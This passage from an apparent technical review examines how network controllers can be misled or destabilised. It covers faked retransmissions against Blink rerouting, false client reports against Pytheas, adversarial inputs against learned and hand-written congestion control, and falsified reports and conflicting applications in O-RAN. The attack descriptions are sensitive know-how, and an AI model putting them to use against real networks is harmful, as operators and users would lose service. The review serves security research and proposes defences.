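where q is the malicious share of connections and T is the average time for which a legitimate connection stays in the sample. The chance can only rise until the reset. When enough of the sample is malicious, the attacker makes those connections retransmit together, and the switch sees what looks like a failed path. The attacker does not even have to complete a connection with the destination, since the switch sees only the packets going past.

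To test the model, Meier and colleagues ran Blink's code in an emulated network with 2,000 legitimate connections and 105 malicious ones, making q about 5%. They took the value of T, 8.37 seconds, from recorded internet traffic. Over 50 runs, malicious connections took about 200 seconds to fill half the sample, well before the reset. The paper also gives a calculated average of 172 seconds, but the printed formula gives about 108 for the same inputs. The runs therefore give a better estimate of the time needed, and the formula is mainly useful for explaining why the malicious share keeps growing.

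The attack is harder where legitimate connections stay in the sample longer. Five per cent of the connections to a popular destination is also a lot for one machine to generate, though Meier and colleagues consider it within reach of a small group of hijacked computers. They report the number of malicious connections in the sample, but not what happens to the traffic after the switch reroutes it.

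A single false reroute misdirects traffic to another path, perhaps one that the attacker can observe, but causes no oscillation or growing disturbance. Repeated false alarms might make the route flap back and forth, a forced oscillation, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Meier and colleagues propose that Blink check the timing of retransmissions. How long a sender waits before retransmitting depends on its round-trip time, so a real failure produces a characteristic spread of waiting times. An attacker would have to imitate that spread, which would be harder for a distant host that doesn't know the round-trip times of the legitimate connections. An attacker on the same path could measure at least some of them.

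### Rerouting one connection at a time

Blink seems to have remained a research prototype, and its code is available in nsg-ethz's *Blink* repository. Its central idea, that stalled TCP connections reveal a broken path sooner than routing protocols do, has since been used at large scale in a form that gives an attacker less leverage. *Staying Alive* (Landa, Saino and colleagues, 2021) describes a system at Fastly, a company that delivers web content from servers close to users. Each server checks whether its own connections are making progress and, if one stalls, moves only that connection to another route. By 2021 the system had been running for over two years and handled about 120 periods of degraded service a day.

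Faking a stall on one connection in such a system moves only that connection. Landa and colleagues chose this design partly for stability, because shifting a lot of traffic at once can overload the new route and cause further failures there. They also limit how often one connection can move. An attacker who can stall thousands of connections together could still shift a lot of traffic, but would need access to all of them.

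The designers planned for some hostile traffic. Before a connection is fully open, the server treats several unanswered replies as a sign of a broken path, and anyone can cause these by sending connection requests and ignoring the replies. During a flood of such requests, Linux stops keeping a record of half-open connections, which turns off this form of detection, a side effect that Landa and colleagues welcome. They also decided against sending the replies more often, which would have detected failures faster, because attackers could have used the server to multiply their own traffic.

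Google uses a similar method called Protective ReRoute. According to Google Cloud, a sender that gets no acknowledgement in time changes a field in its packet headers, which makes the switches choose a different path. *Improving Network Availability with Protective ReRoute (PRR)* (Cheng, 2025) reported about six years of use on all of Google's internal traffic and most of its cloud traffic. The sender does not know whether the new path is better and tries again if it is not.

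### Decisions for whole groups

Pytheas chooses settings, such as video quality or the site a video comes from, for groups of similar clients. A group might be everyone with the same internet provider in the same city. Clients report how well their video is playing, and the system mostly uses the option with the best reports while occasionally trying others. Pooling the reports lets it learn faster than it could from any single client, but also lets a false report affect everyone in the group.

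Suppose site A's true score is 80 and site B's is 70, and the system compares plain averages. If a share f of the clients using A falsely report zero, A's average drops to 80(1 − f), which is below 70 once f exceeds 12.5%. Just over one client in eight can therefore move the rest to the worse site. If B's true score were 78, just over one in 40 would be enough. An attacker on the path can get the same result by dropping some clients' packets, which lowers the scores they honestly report.

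Meier and colleagues suggest looking at the whole distribution of reports. If a few clients do badly while the rest do well, the system can handle those few separately. This would stop the attack in the example, and would also help if the clients had been grouped badly. It would not help if the attacker could degrade service for most of a group.

So far this is misdirection, because the group settles on a worse option. But it can have lasting effects outside the network. Meier and colleagues cite a Google experiment in which people given slower search results searched less, even after the speed returned to normal.

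A controller that moves clients in groups can also overload a site. Meier and colleagues describe an attacker who slows the traffic to one site while favouring another, so that entire groups switch. If sites A and B can each serve 100 clients and each has 60, slowing A's traffic moves its 60 clients to B. Site B, which was not attacked, then has 120 clients and is overloaded.

What happens next depends on how the groups respond, which Meier and colleagues did not model. If the attacker now stops and every group reacts to the same late reports in the same way, all 120 clients move from the overloaded site B to the empty site A and overload it in turn. At the next round of reports, they all move back. This oscillation continues without further false reports because true reports now sustain it. The cause is the same combination of high gain and feedback delay that destabilised the toy sender.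 The gain is high here because a small difference in scores moves every client at once.

If no more than 20 clients could move per round, B would drop from 120 to 100 after one round and the oscillation would not start. The same limit would slow the response to a real failure, because clients at a failed site would need several rounds to leave it. No published test of Pytheas appears to have tried the attacks or the proposed repair, or measured this trade-off.

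## Learned and hand-written congestion control under attack

PCC and Pytheas keep revising their decisions from live traffic, but Orca's policy, the rule it learned for turning measurements into actions, is fixed before deployment. An attacker can therefore look for measurements that lead to bad actions and exploit the same mistake every time.

### How Orca sets the window

Orca's underlying TCP is Cubic, and a neural network periodically corrects the window that Cubic sets. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, list the network's inputs: average throughput, loss rate and queueing delay, the number of acknowledgements, the time since the last report and a smoothed round-trip time, each for the current interval and several earlier ones. Two layers of 256 units and an output layer reduce these to a single number, a, between −1 and 1. Orca then sets

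window = 2^(2a) × Cubic's window.

An output of 0 leaves Cubic's window alone, −1 cuts it to a quarter and 1 multiplies it by four. Cubic carries on from the new window until the next correction. In training, the network received a reward in proportion to

(throughput − ζ × loss) / delay,

where ζ sets the penalty for lost packets. Most of that training took place on links with fairly steady bandwidth.

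An error in one interval changes the inputs in the next. Suppose a link can carry 100 packets in flight without a queue, and a false measurement moves the policy's output a from 0 to −0.5, which cuts the window from 100 packets to 50. In the next interval, the policy receives accurate measurements of halved throughput, fewer acknowledgements and an empty queue. It has to choose its next action from these inputs even if the attacker has already stopped. If its training covered similar situations, it will probably raise the window again, but otherwise it may cut the window further. Image classifiers don't have this problem, because altering one photograph does not change the next. Small errors can also add up. An output stuck at −0.1 cuts the window by 13% per interval, and halves it in five intervals if Cubic adds nothing in the meantime.

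### Early evidence of fragility

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Good Learning, Bad Performance*, attacked congestion controllers trained by reinforcement learning. An outside attacker cannot read the policy's inputs, because the sender computes them internally. The attack therefore estimated the inputs, calculated a disturbance to push the policy towards a bad action, and applied it automatically. The paper reports about 50% less throughput, more than 36 times the latency and 45% more packet loss. Sending more cautiously usually lowers throughput but also shortens the queue, so caution alone does not explain the higher latency.

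Orca can also go wrong without an attacker. When Yang, Saxena and colleagues added random noise of up to 5% to its measured queueing delay, it lost as much as 18% of its utilisation, the share of the link's capacity that it uses. On some bandwidth traces, which are recorded or invented sequences of link capacity, the same noise improved its performance. In another test, without noise, the queue was short and Cubic kept raising the window above 100. But Orca's neural network kept pulling it back below 50, which requires an output below −0.5, and the sending rate stayed low for a long time. This looks like a bad state that persists after its cause has gone, although the changing bandwidth may have prolonged it.

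These results made learned controllers look fragile, but neither study compared them with hand-written ones under an adversary suited to each. Hand-written TCP congestion control had also proved vulnerable. In *Automated Attack Discovery in TCP Congestion Control Using a Model-guided Approach*, Jero, Hoque and colleagues used forged and altered acknowledgements to find 11 classes of attack, eight of them previously unknown, on five TCP implementations.

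### False round-trip times

For CCLab, Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an adversary to attack both learned and hand-written controllers. At regular intervals, the adversary observed the state of the connection and chose how to interfere next. It could falsify one of the controller's inputs or change the link's bandwidth, but it did not alter the controller's code.

The falsified input was the minimum round-trip time, which a sender uses to estimate how long a round trip takes when the queue is empty. If the true minimum is 20 milliseconds and the latest trip took 25, the queue added 5 milliseconds. With a false minimum of 10, the sender calculates a queueing delay of 15 milliseconds instead of 5 and may slow down unnecessarily.

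At first the adversary's reward was simply the negative of Orca's. Against Orca and Canopy, a controller developed from Orca with formal checks during training, the adversary mainly lengthened the queue. Against BBR and Vegas it reduced throughput but also shortened the queue, which might have been an acceptable trade. The researchers could not compare the two kinds of damage, so they changed the reward to

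−utilisation − penalty,

where the penalty applies whenever the queueing delay is below the controller's normal average. The adversary now had to waste capacity while keeping the queue at least as long as usual. The table gives average utilisation in per cent over 14 simulated bandwidth traces.

| Controller | No interference | Minimum altered by up to 5% | Minimum altered by up to 50% | Largest loss (percentage points) |
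|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy (learned) | 94.3 | 94.2 | 91.7 | 2.6 |
| Orca (learned) | 81.4 | 80.5 | 73.7 | 7.7 |
| Vegas (hand-written) | 70.9 | 70.8 | 60.3 | 10.6 |
| BBR (hand-written) | 81.5 | 76.9 | 66.8 | 14.7 |

Orca lost less than one point at 5%. The 18% in the earlier noise test came from altering a different input and was the worst result on any trace, not an average, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

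Part of Canopy's advantage may come from its long queue, which averaged 19 milliseconds without interference, compared with 3 to 6 milliseconds for the others. Queued packets keep a link busy when the window is briefly too small. This explanation does not work for Orca, whose normal queue was shorter than BBR's.

On traces recorded from mobile networks, changes of up to 50% again lowered capacity use less for the learned controllers (1 percentage point for Canopy and 4 for Orca) than for BBR (7) and Vegas (11). But BBR started from a higher level than Orca and still used more of the capacity under attack, 83% compared with 79%.

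Few attackers could do this in practice, since they would need to tamper with the sender's measurements. Chen and colleagues present the test as a way to find out which inputs a controller depends on.

### Adversarial bandwidth

Changing the bandwidth is more realistic, because competing traffic does so constantly. The adversary could set any value from 1 to 96 megabits per second. With no other restriction, it learned to jump between the two extremes, which would defeat almost any controller and reveals little about a particular one. Chen and colleagues therefore limited the average change between consecutive steps to 48 megabits per second. This limit is still loose, because it allows a jump between the extremes roughly every other step, and independent random values from the same range would differ by only about 32 megabits per second on average.

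The researchers trained a separate adversary against each of six controllers, kept each adversary's most damaging trace, and ran every controller on all six traces. For comparison, they used random traces within the same limit. Illinois is a hand-written controller that uses both loss and delay, and LP is a low-priority one for background transfers. The figures are again utilisation in per cent.

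| Controller | Random traces | Trace made for it | Worst of the six traces | Largest loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy (learned) | 89.7 | 82.7 | 82.7 | 7 |
| Orca (learned) | 95.6 | 85.5 | 83.5 | 12 |
| Vegas | 65.2 | 48.4 | 48.4 | 17 |
| Illinois | 98.7 | 83.6 | 80.3 | 18 |
| Cubic | 94.5 | 86.8 | 75.7 | 19 |
| LP | 85.6 | 75.4 | 56.0 | 30 |

The two learned controllers have the smallest losses in the last column, but the gap depends on including traces designed to attack other controllers. Cubic lost about 8 points and LP 10 on the traces designed to attack them, much the same as Orca's 10. Cubic did worst on a trace from the adversary trained against Vegas, and LP did worst on one from the adversary trained against Canopy. On the trace designed to attack Orca, three of the hand-written controllers used over 90% of the capacity, while Orca used 85.5%.

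Taking the worst of the six is still reasonable, because every trace obeyed the same limit and an attacker could use any of them. It also shows that the adversaries had not found the most harmful traces. The losses in the table are therefore minimum estimates of the damage an attacker could do, and a better search could change the order.

### Larger changes, smaller losses

On the trace made for Canopy, Chen and colleagues found that the learned controllers changed the window far more than the hand-written ones, so gentler adjustment does not explain how well they did. The average change was about 6,500 for Orca and 7,100 for Canopy, compared with 160 to 950 for the hand-written controllers. The order was nearly the same on a logarithmic measure, which gives less weight to very large windows.

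Their explanation is that the learned controllers respond at the right time. In a sample run, Orca's window rose and fell with the available bandwidth, while Cubic's followed it only loosely. The explanation is plausible but is based on examples, without a measure of how closely each window tracked the bandwidth across all the runs. It is also consistent with the stability limit, because the emulated link's fixed delay was only 10 milliseconds, short enough to allow a high gain. On a longer path, the same large corrections could overshoot.

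LP's failure shows how an adversary can exploit a slow response. LP backs off when delay rises, before packets are lost, so that it does not slow more important traffic. The adversary repeatedly raised the bandwidth to a peak and lowered it again. Each fall left some packets in the queue, but too few to push the delay past LP's threshold. After several cycles the accumulated delay crossed the threshold, and LP cut its window sharply, even though the bandwidth might have been rising by then. It rebuilt the window slowly and often had to cut it again before it could use the next peak. Orca used 93% of the capacity on the same trace.

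This is a forced oscillation, since the changing bandwidth drives the cycle. Some of LP's 30-point loss is also by design, because a low-priority sender is supposed to give way at the first sign of a queue. For the other controllers, Chen and colleagues measured utilisation and delay but not whether the window settled once the bandwidth stopped changing, so their results are evidence about lost throughput but not about stability.

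### Retraining on the attacks

A learned controller can be trained further on traces that made it perform badly. Chen and colleagues continued training the finished Orca policy, using an adversarial trace 20% of the time and an ordinary one otherwise. On the trace made for the original Orca, utilisation rose from 85.49% to 91.66% and the average queueing delay fell from 62 to 58 milliseconds. Orca's utilisation then exceeded Canopy's, which was about 87% on the same trace.

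The improvement made performance worse in some respects on ordinary links. On one set of simulated traces, utilisation rose by a percentage point, but queueing delay increased from 14 to 21 milliseconds. On random traces, utilisation fell from 95.58% to either 94.65% or 90.82%. The paper gives both figures for what appears to be the same test.

The result also depended heavily on the share of adversarial traces used in retraining. When they were used 10% of the time, utilisation on the adversarial trace dropped to 80%, below that of the untouched policy. When they were used 80% of the time, it was 90%, but Orca used only 34% of the capacity on random traces. This uneven pattern suggests that the outcome of a single training run may be partly luck. Chen and colleagues report no test in which a new adversary was trained against the improved Orca, so although the retrained policy resists the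 old attack, it may have acquired a different weakness.

### Failures in hand-written controllers

*AdvNet* (Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues, 2026) searched for network conditions that harm congestion control, testing 27 implementations from the Linux kernel, none of them learned. AdvNet sets the whole sequence of bandwidths and delays before a run, whereas CCLab's adversary reacts during it. A genetic algorithm keeps the most harmful sequences, combines parts of them and changes some values at random. Emulated runs vary, so the highest score among hundreds of sequences is partly luck. AdvNet therefore retests the best 25 in rounds, dropping the weaker half after each until a few are left.

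The search needs a way to exclude hopeless conditions, such as a link with no capacity. AdvNet therefore compares the target with a reference controller under the same conditions:

score = (reference's result − target's result) / the larger of the two.

If the reference controller does well, good performance was possible under those network conditions. Ahmed and colleagues tested each of 17 single-path controllers with each of the others as the reference, once judging throughput alone and once giving throughput and delay equal weight. AdvNet found conditions that put the target at a disadvantage in 448 of the 544 pairings, and every controller had at least one substantial weakness.

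AdvNet's ranking differed from CCLab's. LP, which lost the most in CCLab, was among the most robust in AdvNet when only throughput counted. CCLab compares a controller with its own performance on random traces, while AdvNet compares it with its rivals. AdvNet also varies the delay from 5 to 100 milliseconds, whereas CCLab kept it fixed. A controller's place in either ranking is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform under other kinds of interference.

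Some of the failures were bugs in the kernel. In one, AdvNet kept the delay high for about a second and then cut it abruptly, so newer packets overtook older ones. BBR's sender treated the late packets as lost and resent one. When the original and the copy both arrived, the receiver failed to update its acknowledgements, and the connection stalled until a timer expired. The researchers could not reproduce this in a newer kernel. In another case, BBR and Cubic shared a link, and one connection ran normally for 40 to 80 seconds, then dropped to sending one packet at a time for the rest of the run. BBR's developers acknowledged the problem.

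AdvNet can also compare two versions of the same controller. Under some conditions, the first version of BBR achieved more than five times the throughput of the third. In one example, the third version stayed slow throughout the test but gradually recovered in a longer run, so it was converging slowly rather than failing permanently.

The fairness test is closer to a test of stability, because it continued for a minute after the bandwidth and delay stopped changing. In the last ten seconds, Cubic was still getting 12 times as much throughput as the first version of BBR. When the third version was used instead, BBR got 11.6 times as much as Cubic. The disturbance had ended most of a minute earlier, so the network was either stuck in a bad state or very slow to leave one.

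Even a feature meant to improve performance can mislead a hand-written controller. DChannel sends small packets over a fast path with little capacity and large ones over a slower path with more. Most packets early in a connection are small, so TCP measures a short round trip and sets short timeouts. When large packets then take the slower path, the timers expire and TCP cuts its rate, although no packets have been lost. AdvNet found conditions in which DChannel was three times slower than the high-capacity path alone.

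### Is either kind more fragile?

Together, CCLab and AdvNet are good evidence against a general rule that learned controllers break more easily than hand-written ones. Hand-written controllers have plenty of weaknesses, and in CCLab they usually lost more performance. But CCLab covers only two learned controllers, Orca and Canopy, and Canopy is built on Orca, so in effect it tested a single learned design on one kind of emulated link.

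It also left the link's delay unchanged. Chen and colleagues expected delay to matter less than bandwidth, but an experiment by Mazilu and colleagues suggests otherwise. Every ten seconds they changed both the bandwidth, between 1 and 100 megabits per second, and the round-trip time without queueing, between 20 and 200 milliseconds. Cubic did best, and BBR's third version came close. Sage did worst, and Astraea, a learned controller from 2024, got less than half the available throughput. Orca's rate collapsed when the round-trip time became much longer.

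The cause is that these policies estimate queueing delay by subtracting the minimum round-trip time from the current one. If the shortest trip so far took 20 milliseconds and the route then changes to one that takes 120, the sender calculates a queueing delay of 100 milliseconds even though there is no queue. Slowing down cannot shorten the new route, so the error remains until the sender discards its old minimum. Cubic avoids this mistake because it reacts to lost packets.

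When the researchers instead varied the bandwidth and dropped up to 5% of packets at random, the three trained policies, Orca, Sage and Astraea, coped with the losses. Cubic's rate stayed low, and BBR's collapsed because the average loss exceeded a 2% limit in its design. PCC Vivace did better than all three trained policies, though its performance also fell at the higher loss rates.

An attacker on the path can both delay and drop packets, and would do more damage by delaying them against Orca and dropping them against Cubic. Asking which kind of controller is more fragile in general may not be very useful, because the results of these experiments depended on which measurements a controller relied on and whether its designers had prepared it for the change.

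### Several learned senders on one link

Most of these tests involved a single connection. When several connections share a link, each sender's actions affect the conditions the others measure, which a policy trained alone has never encountered. *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control* (Liao, Tian and colleagues, 2024) reports that an Aurora sender left the others almost no bandwidth. Aurora's reward depended only on its own throughput, delay and losses, so taking the whole link had earned it a high reward in training.

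Orca was supposed to inherit fairness from Cubic, whose proportional cuts after each loss even out the senders' shares. But Liao and colleagues point out that Orca's neural network can undo those cuts. If Cubic reduces a window from 100 packets to 70, an output of about 0.26 restores it to 100. When Mazilu and colleagues ran two Orca connections on a link whose buffer held one round trip's worth of data, one consistently got more than twice the throughput of the other. In a sample run, their windows oscillated around this unequal split.

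When the buffer was four times as large and Orca started before a competing Cubic connection, the two senders' shares of the link repeatedly approached equality and then moved apart. The link's capacity and delay were constant, so the interaction between the controllers must have sustained the oscillation. This is one of the few plausible examples of sustained oscillation in tests of learned congestion control. Sage's sending rate also oscillated on networks outside its training range, which slowed its convergence.

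Vivace shows how hard it is to choose one gain for every network. Its gain converts a difference in score into a change of rate. Liao and colleagues found that on a link with a 120-millisecond round trip, three Vivace senders barely reached equal shares of the bandwidth before their transfers ended. Raising the gain fixed this, but it made Vivace so unstable on a 12-millisecond path that it hardly converged at all.

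This result is the opposite of the toy loop's, where a longer delay is more dangerous. Noise may be the reason. Vivace's trials last about one round trip, and at 100 megabits per second a 12-millisecond trial contains about 100 full-sized packets, compared with 1,000 in a 120-millisecond trial. Scores based on fewer packets would be less reliable, and a larger factor would turn their errors into larger rate changes.

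Congestion control can also be unstable when a large language model runs it. In *CCA Reimagined* (2026), a language model set the window sizes for three senders. With a limited version of the system, the senders repeatedly sent too much, lost packets and cut back sharply, although their long-run averages were close. In other runs, their shares were uneven at first but became nearly equal as the model received more measurements.

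Liao and colleagues designed Astraea to solve the fairness problem. They trained many senders together and added fairness and stability to the reward, using information about every connection that is available only during training. In their tests, competing senders ended up with almost equal shares. Mazilu and colleagues confirmed this for conditions close to the training conditions, but on a 200-millisecond path the first sender to start kept most of the capacity. They also noticed that in the published test settings, the link itself divided capacity equally between connections, which may have made the original results look better.

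The order in which senders start can affect how they share capacity, even on an ordinary path. Mazilu and colleagues ran Orca against Cubic with a 100-millisecond round trip and a buffer that held one round trip's worth of data. If Cubic started first, the two settled into equal shares. If Orca started first, it took nearly everything. An Orca sender that joins a full link never measures the true minimum delay or the full bandwidth, so it behaves less aggressively. With a larger buffer, an Orca sender that started second got almost no capacity. An attacker who controls only a host might be able to exploit this by opening an ordinary Cubic connection before the victim's transfer begins, without forging or delaying packets. Nobody appears to have tested this as an attack.

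## False reports and conflicting controllers in mobile networks

Unlike a TCP sender, which measures its own connection, controllers in a mobile network mostly rely on measurements that other equipment collects and reports, so an attacker can mislead them by changing the reports. Several controllers may also adjust the same base station at once, and they can work against each other even when every report is accurate.

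### The control loop of an open radio network

The radio access network is the part of a mobile network that connects phones to base stations. Traditionally, one vendor supplied its hardware and control software as a closed unit. O-RAN splits the base station into parts that different vendors can supply and adds a controller that runs third-party applications, called xApps. *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* (Dayaratne, Vo and colleagues, 2024) lists 14 commercial O-RAN deployments and 26 field trials as of May 2024.

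Base stations report performance figures such as throughput, signal strength and load to the controller. The applications read these figures from a shared database, make a decision and send commands back, all within 10 milliseconds to 1 second. A second controller runs slower applications, called rApps, on cycles that can last minutes or hours.

One of the main tasks is traffic steering, which is deciding which cell (the area one base station covers) should serve each phone. *Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version that uses four applications. The first writes incoming reports to the database, and the second scans them every 10 milliseconds for phones with unusual service quality. The third predicts the quality each of those phones would get from every neighbouring cell. The fourth compares the predictions and may order a handover, which moves the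 phone to another cell. The move changes the load on both cells, which in turn changes the next reports.

### Who can alter the reports

A compromised base station can falsify its own reports. A dishonest operator can too, and may have a financial motive, because companies increasingly share networks and may be paid according to how many phones their cells serve.

An attacker with access to the interface between the base stations and the controller could change reports in transit. O-RAN's security rules require certificates and encrypted connections, but Dayaratne and colleagues cite a demonstration that the software managing the base stations' connections used unencrypted HTTP.

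A malicious application can alter the reports after they arrive. Dayaratne and colleagues consider this the cheapest route, since it needs no radio equipment. Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025) describe the safeguards in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*. An application needs a signed certificate, must pass an integrity check and can access only the data its role requires. But hostile code or a backdoor can lie dormant during these checks, and most controllers do not monitor how an application behaves afterwards. An operator may also let an application write data that it only needs to read.

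An attacker outside the network can make true reports misleading by changing the radio conditions. In *Unmasking Vulnerabilities*, Ergu, Nguyen and colleagues considered fake phones and jammers that distort the signals a base station measures. Their attack on a learned controller that divides radio capacity among users cut data rates by up to 40% and packet delivery by up to 77.74%.

### Experiments with false reports

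Aizikovich and colleagues connected real O-RAN controller software to a simulated network of six cells and 50 moving phones. A malicious cell trained its own copy of the prediction model and used it to find small changes to its reports that would make the real model overestimate the cell's service. The simulator ran in a closed loop with the controller, carrying out its handover orders and sending back new reports.

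The malicious cell's average number of phones rose from 4.27 to 10.61, or 2.5 times the normal level. (The paper calls this "248.5% greater", but the increase is 148.5%.) A neighbouring cell dropped from 14.3 phones to 8.2, and to 7.2 in a second scenario with two malicious cells. The figures seem to come from one run of each scenario, so their exact size means little. They show a bad operating point, in which phones use a cell that would not otherwise have been chosen for them.

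Gajjar and colleagues attacked an application that detects jamming. Their attacker could not inspect the application's model, but trained copies of it from its observed inputs and outputs. The attacker then used the copies to calculate a separate change for each input, of up to 0.2 in the model's input units. Changes calculated with the most effective copy reduced the model's accuracy to 6%, while those from four other copies left it between 50% and 81%.

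Calculating a new change for every input takes too long for a loop that must finish within a second. The researchers therefore also prepared a single change in advance that the attacker could add to any input. With the same limit of 0.2, this left accuracy at 73%, and raising the limit to 0.5 lowered it to 36%. The loop's speed therefore gives it some protection. The next decision may also undo the effect of a false input, so the attacker has to keep interfering. Slower applications lack this protection, and a wrong decision by one of them can remain in effect for minutes or hours. Gajjar and colleagues report that their attack was also highly effective against a power-saving rApp in tests on an emulator.

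In *KPI Poisoning*, Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues (2025) compared the likely harm from false reports across six uses of the fast controller. They rated traffic steering and energy saving most severe, because false reports could cause widespread wrong handovers or switch off cells that people need. They rated three other uses moderate and one low. These ratings are based on argument, as the paper's experiment tests a detector for false reports and does not measure how the reports affect a closed loop.

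In the paper, an application follows a simple rule: it gives a phone one more resource block, a small unit of frequency and time, for every X megabits per second by which its throughput falls short. This rule implies that if an attacker always reports a shortfall of 2X, the application adds two blocks after every report. A phone that starts with 10 of a cell's 50 blocks would have all of them after 20 reports. A second rule takes back unused blocks, so the attacker would also have to falsify the usage figures. Otherwise the application might keep adding and removing blocks.

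### From a false report to repeated handover

Suppose cells A and B serve 30 phones each, and a controller balances the load by moving half the reported difference in phones to the cell reporting fewer. Cell B falsely reports 10 phones. The controller then moves 10 phones from A to B, leaving 20 in A and 40 in B. If B keeps reporting 20 fewer phones than it has, its next report is 20, the same as A's, and the controller stops. The load stays uneven but does not oscillate, much as in the rogue cell experiment.

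When the false reports stop, the controller receives the true figures of 20 and 40 and moves 10 phones back. An attacker can cause a forced oscillation, with 20 handovers per cycle, by switching the false reports on and off.

Delay makes the attack easier. Moving one phone changes the difference between the cells by two, so moving half the difference gives a gain of 1. This is exactly the stability limit when the reports are one decision old. A single false report of 10 phones is then enough to start a swing that never fades:

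| Decision | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones in cell B | 30 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

Every report after the first is true, yet the controller orders 40 handovers every six decisions. If it moved only a quarter of the difference each time, the swing would die out. Ignoring differences of 10 phones or fewer would not stop this swing, but it would keep small everyday imbalances from starting one. The loop could therefore look stable until somebody attacked it. Real traffic steering chooses a cell for each phone separately, so the example shows only that such a swing is possible.

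No published study appears to have measured repeated handover under attack. Ergu and colleagues measured lost throughput, and Gajjar and colleagues reported wrong decisions and lost performance. Aizikovich and colleagues came closest, because their system recorded how many phones entered and left each cell as input for a detector. But their paper reports only how many phones each cell served, which cannot distinguish phones that moved once from phones that kept moving back and forth.

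Engineers know this problem from ordinary operation as ping-pong handover. In *LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp for Explainable and Safe Automation* (2026), a robot dog with a 5G connection walked back and forth across the boundary between two indoor cells and caused a rapid series of handovers. The usual remedy is to require a neighbouring cell's signal to be stronger by a set margin before the phone moves. An application described in *GENESIS* (2026) raises this margin by 1 decibel whenever a phone goes from one cell to another and back within ten seconds. In a trial with no attacker, five such events raised it from 5 to 10 decibels. If the margin applies to every phone and nothing lowers it again, one person walking back and forth could make other phones stay too long with a fading cell.

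### Two sound controllers and one resource

Suppose one application saves energy by removing three resource blocks at a time while a cell has more than 20, and another raises throughput by adding three at a time while the cell has fewer than 23. Each would settle if it ran alone, but together they move the allocation between 20 and 23 forever, because no number of blocks meets both stopping conditions.

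The O-RAN Alliance, which writes the specifications, calls this a direct conflict because both applications set the same parameter. In an indirect conflict, they set different parameters that are visibly connected, as when one application sets a station's transmission power and another switches the station off. In an implicit conflict, the applications also interfere through a side effect, but it is hard to detect.

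In *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) measured a direct conflict over the air with three phones. One application favoured a priority group of users, and a second divided capacity equally between two groups. Both acted every ten seconds. With one phone in each group, their formulas gave the same result and throughput was steady. When a third phone joined the priority group, throughput fluctuated, and in one run a phone's rate swung between about 10 and 24 megabits per second. The standard deviation averaged 2.96 megabits per second over ten runs. It fell to 0.65 in ten more runs in which the controller always rejected the second application's conflicting commands.

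The paper attributes the fluctuations to the conflict, and the comparison supports that. But the paper's formulas imply that the non-priority group's share should have alternated only between 42% and 50% of capacity, which is too small a change to explain a rate that more than doubles. Something else, perhaps the disruption from each reallocation, must have made the swing larger.

*PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) reports a conflict that produced larger changes in allocation. On a radio network emulator, adding an energy-saving application to one that maximised throughput cut median throughput by about half, although a table in the paper gives a loss of 32% for this pair. Swings in the allocation grew as the two applications' preferred settings moved further apart. However, both applications drew random allocations around a fixed average every 250 milliseconds, regardless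 of the network's state, and overwrote each other's commands. The experiment therefore does not demonstrate feedback instability. The paper also tested three learned applications that shared a goal and found little conflict between them.

Timing affects which application prevails. Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, used applications that respond to demand in steps of three blocks. They predicted the combined behaviour by weighting each application according to how often it acts:

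weight = (1/τ) / (sum of 1/τ over all applications),

where τ is the time between an application's commands. If the energy saver acts every 2 seconds and the other every 10, their weights are 5/6 and 1/6. The predictions were mostly close to the measurements. The method assumes that neither application changes its decisions much in response to the other, so it may fail when the feedback between them is strong, which is also when instability is most likely.

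Even when two applications send commands at the same rate, one application's setting can be in force most of the time if its command always arrives just after the other's. If each sends one command a second and the second application's command arrives 200 milliseconds after the first's, the second application's setting is in force 80% of the time. An attacker who can delay messages might therefore decide which application's setting is in force longer, without falsifying any report.

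Conflicts between controllers cause only some repeated, or ping-pong, handovers. *Detection and mitigation of indirect conflicts between xApps* (2023) simulated one application that balances load between cells and another that tunes handover settings. Giving the handover application priority reduced ping-pong handovers by only about 3%, from 3,371 to 3,273, so most of them had other causes. *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC* (2023) used the same pair of applications, and giving the handover application priority cut the total number of handovers by over 7%. Giving the load-balancing application priority cut blocked calls by over 7% but led to more handovers.

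Some conflicts also resolve without intervention. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) simulated two applications that made opposing requests for transmission power, one to widen coverage and the other to save energy. A method that waited to see whether performance would recover made 30% fewer unnecessary interventions and still kept signal strength within its statistical safety limit.

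### Is misleading one controller enough?

In principle, an attacker can make an allocation swing back and forth by sending false reports to only one of the two applications that control it. Suppose the energy saver allows up to 26 blocks and the throughput application requires at least 20. Any allocation from 20 to 26 meets both limits, so neither application changes it. If an attacker exaggerates the amount of waiting traffic so that the throughput application requires at least 29, the allocation starts to move between 26 and 29. The energy saver receives true reports throughout and works as designed. The swings stop when the false reports stop, but the attacker does not have to time the reports, because the two applications produce the swings themselves.

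An attacker may not need a false report. In the test by Sultana and colleagues, the conflict began when an ordinary phone joined the priority group, and anyone with access to that group could have started it the same way. They tested a remedy that always favours one application. This would have stopped the swing, but if an attacker misled the favoured application, the other could not counteract it.

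Nobody seems to have tested an attack on one of two interacting radio applications. The measured conflicts occurred without an attacker, and the experiments with false reports each covered a single application or decision chain. In their review, Belter and Głąbowski found no common mechanism for checking that controllers that are acceptable on their own are also safe together.

### Networks managed by language-model agents

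Researchers have proposed using agents built on large language models to manage future mobile networks. In *6G Needs Agents*, Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2026) place these agents in a layer above the existing control system. The agents would interpret an operator's goals and propose actions, which fixed policies would check before anything changed. The paper's experiments tested only language models' answers to network reasoning tasks, and no agent controlled a live network loop. No single model met the requirements for speed, capacity and accuracy together.

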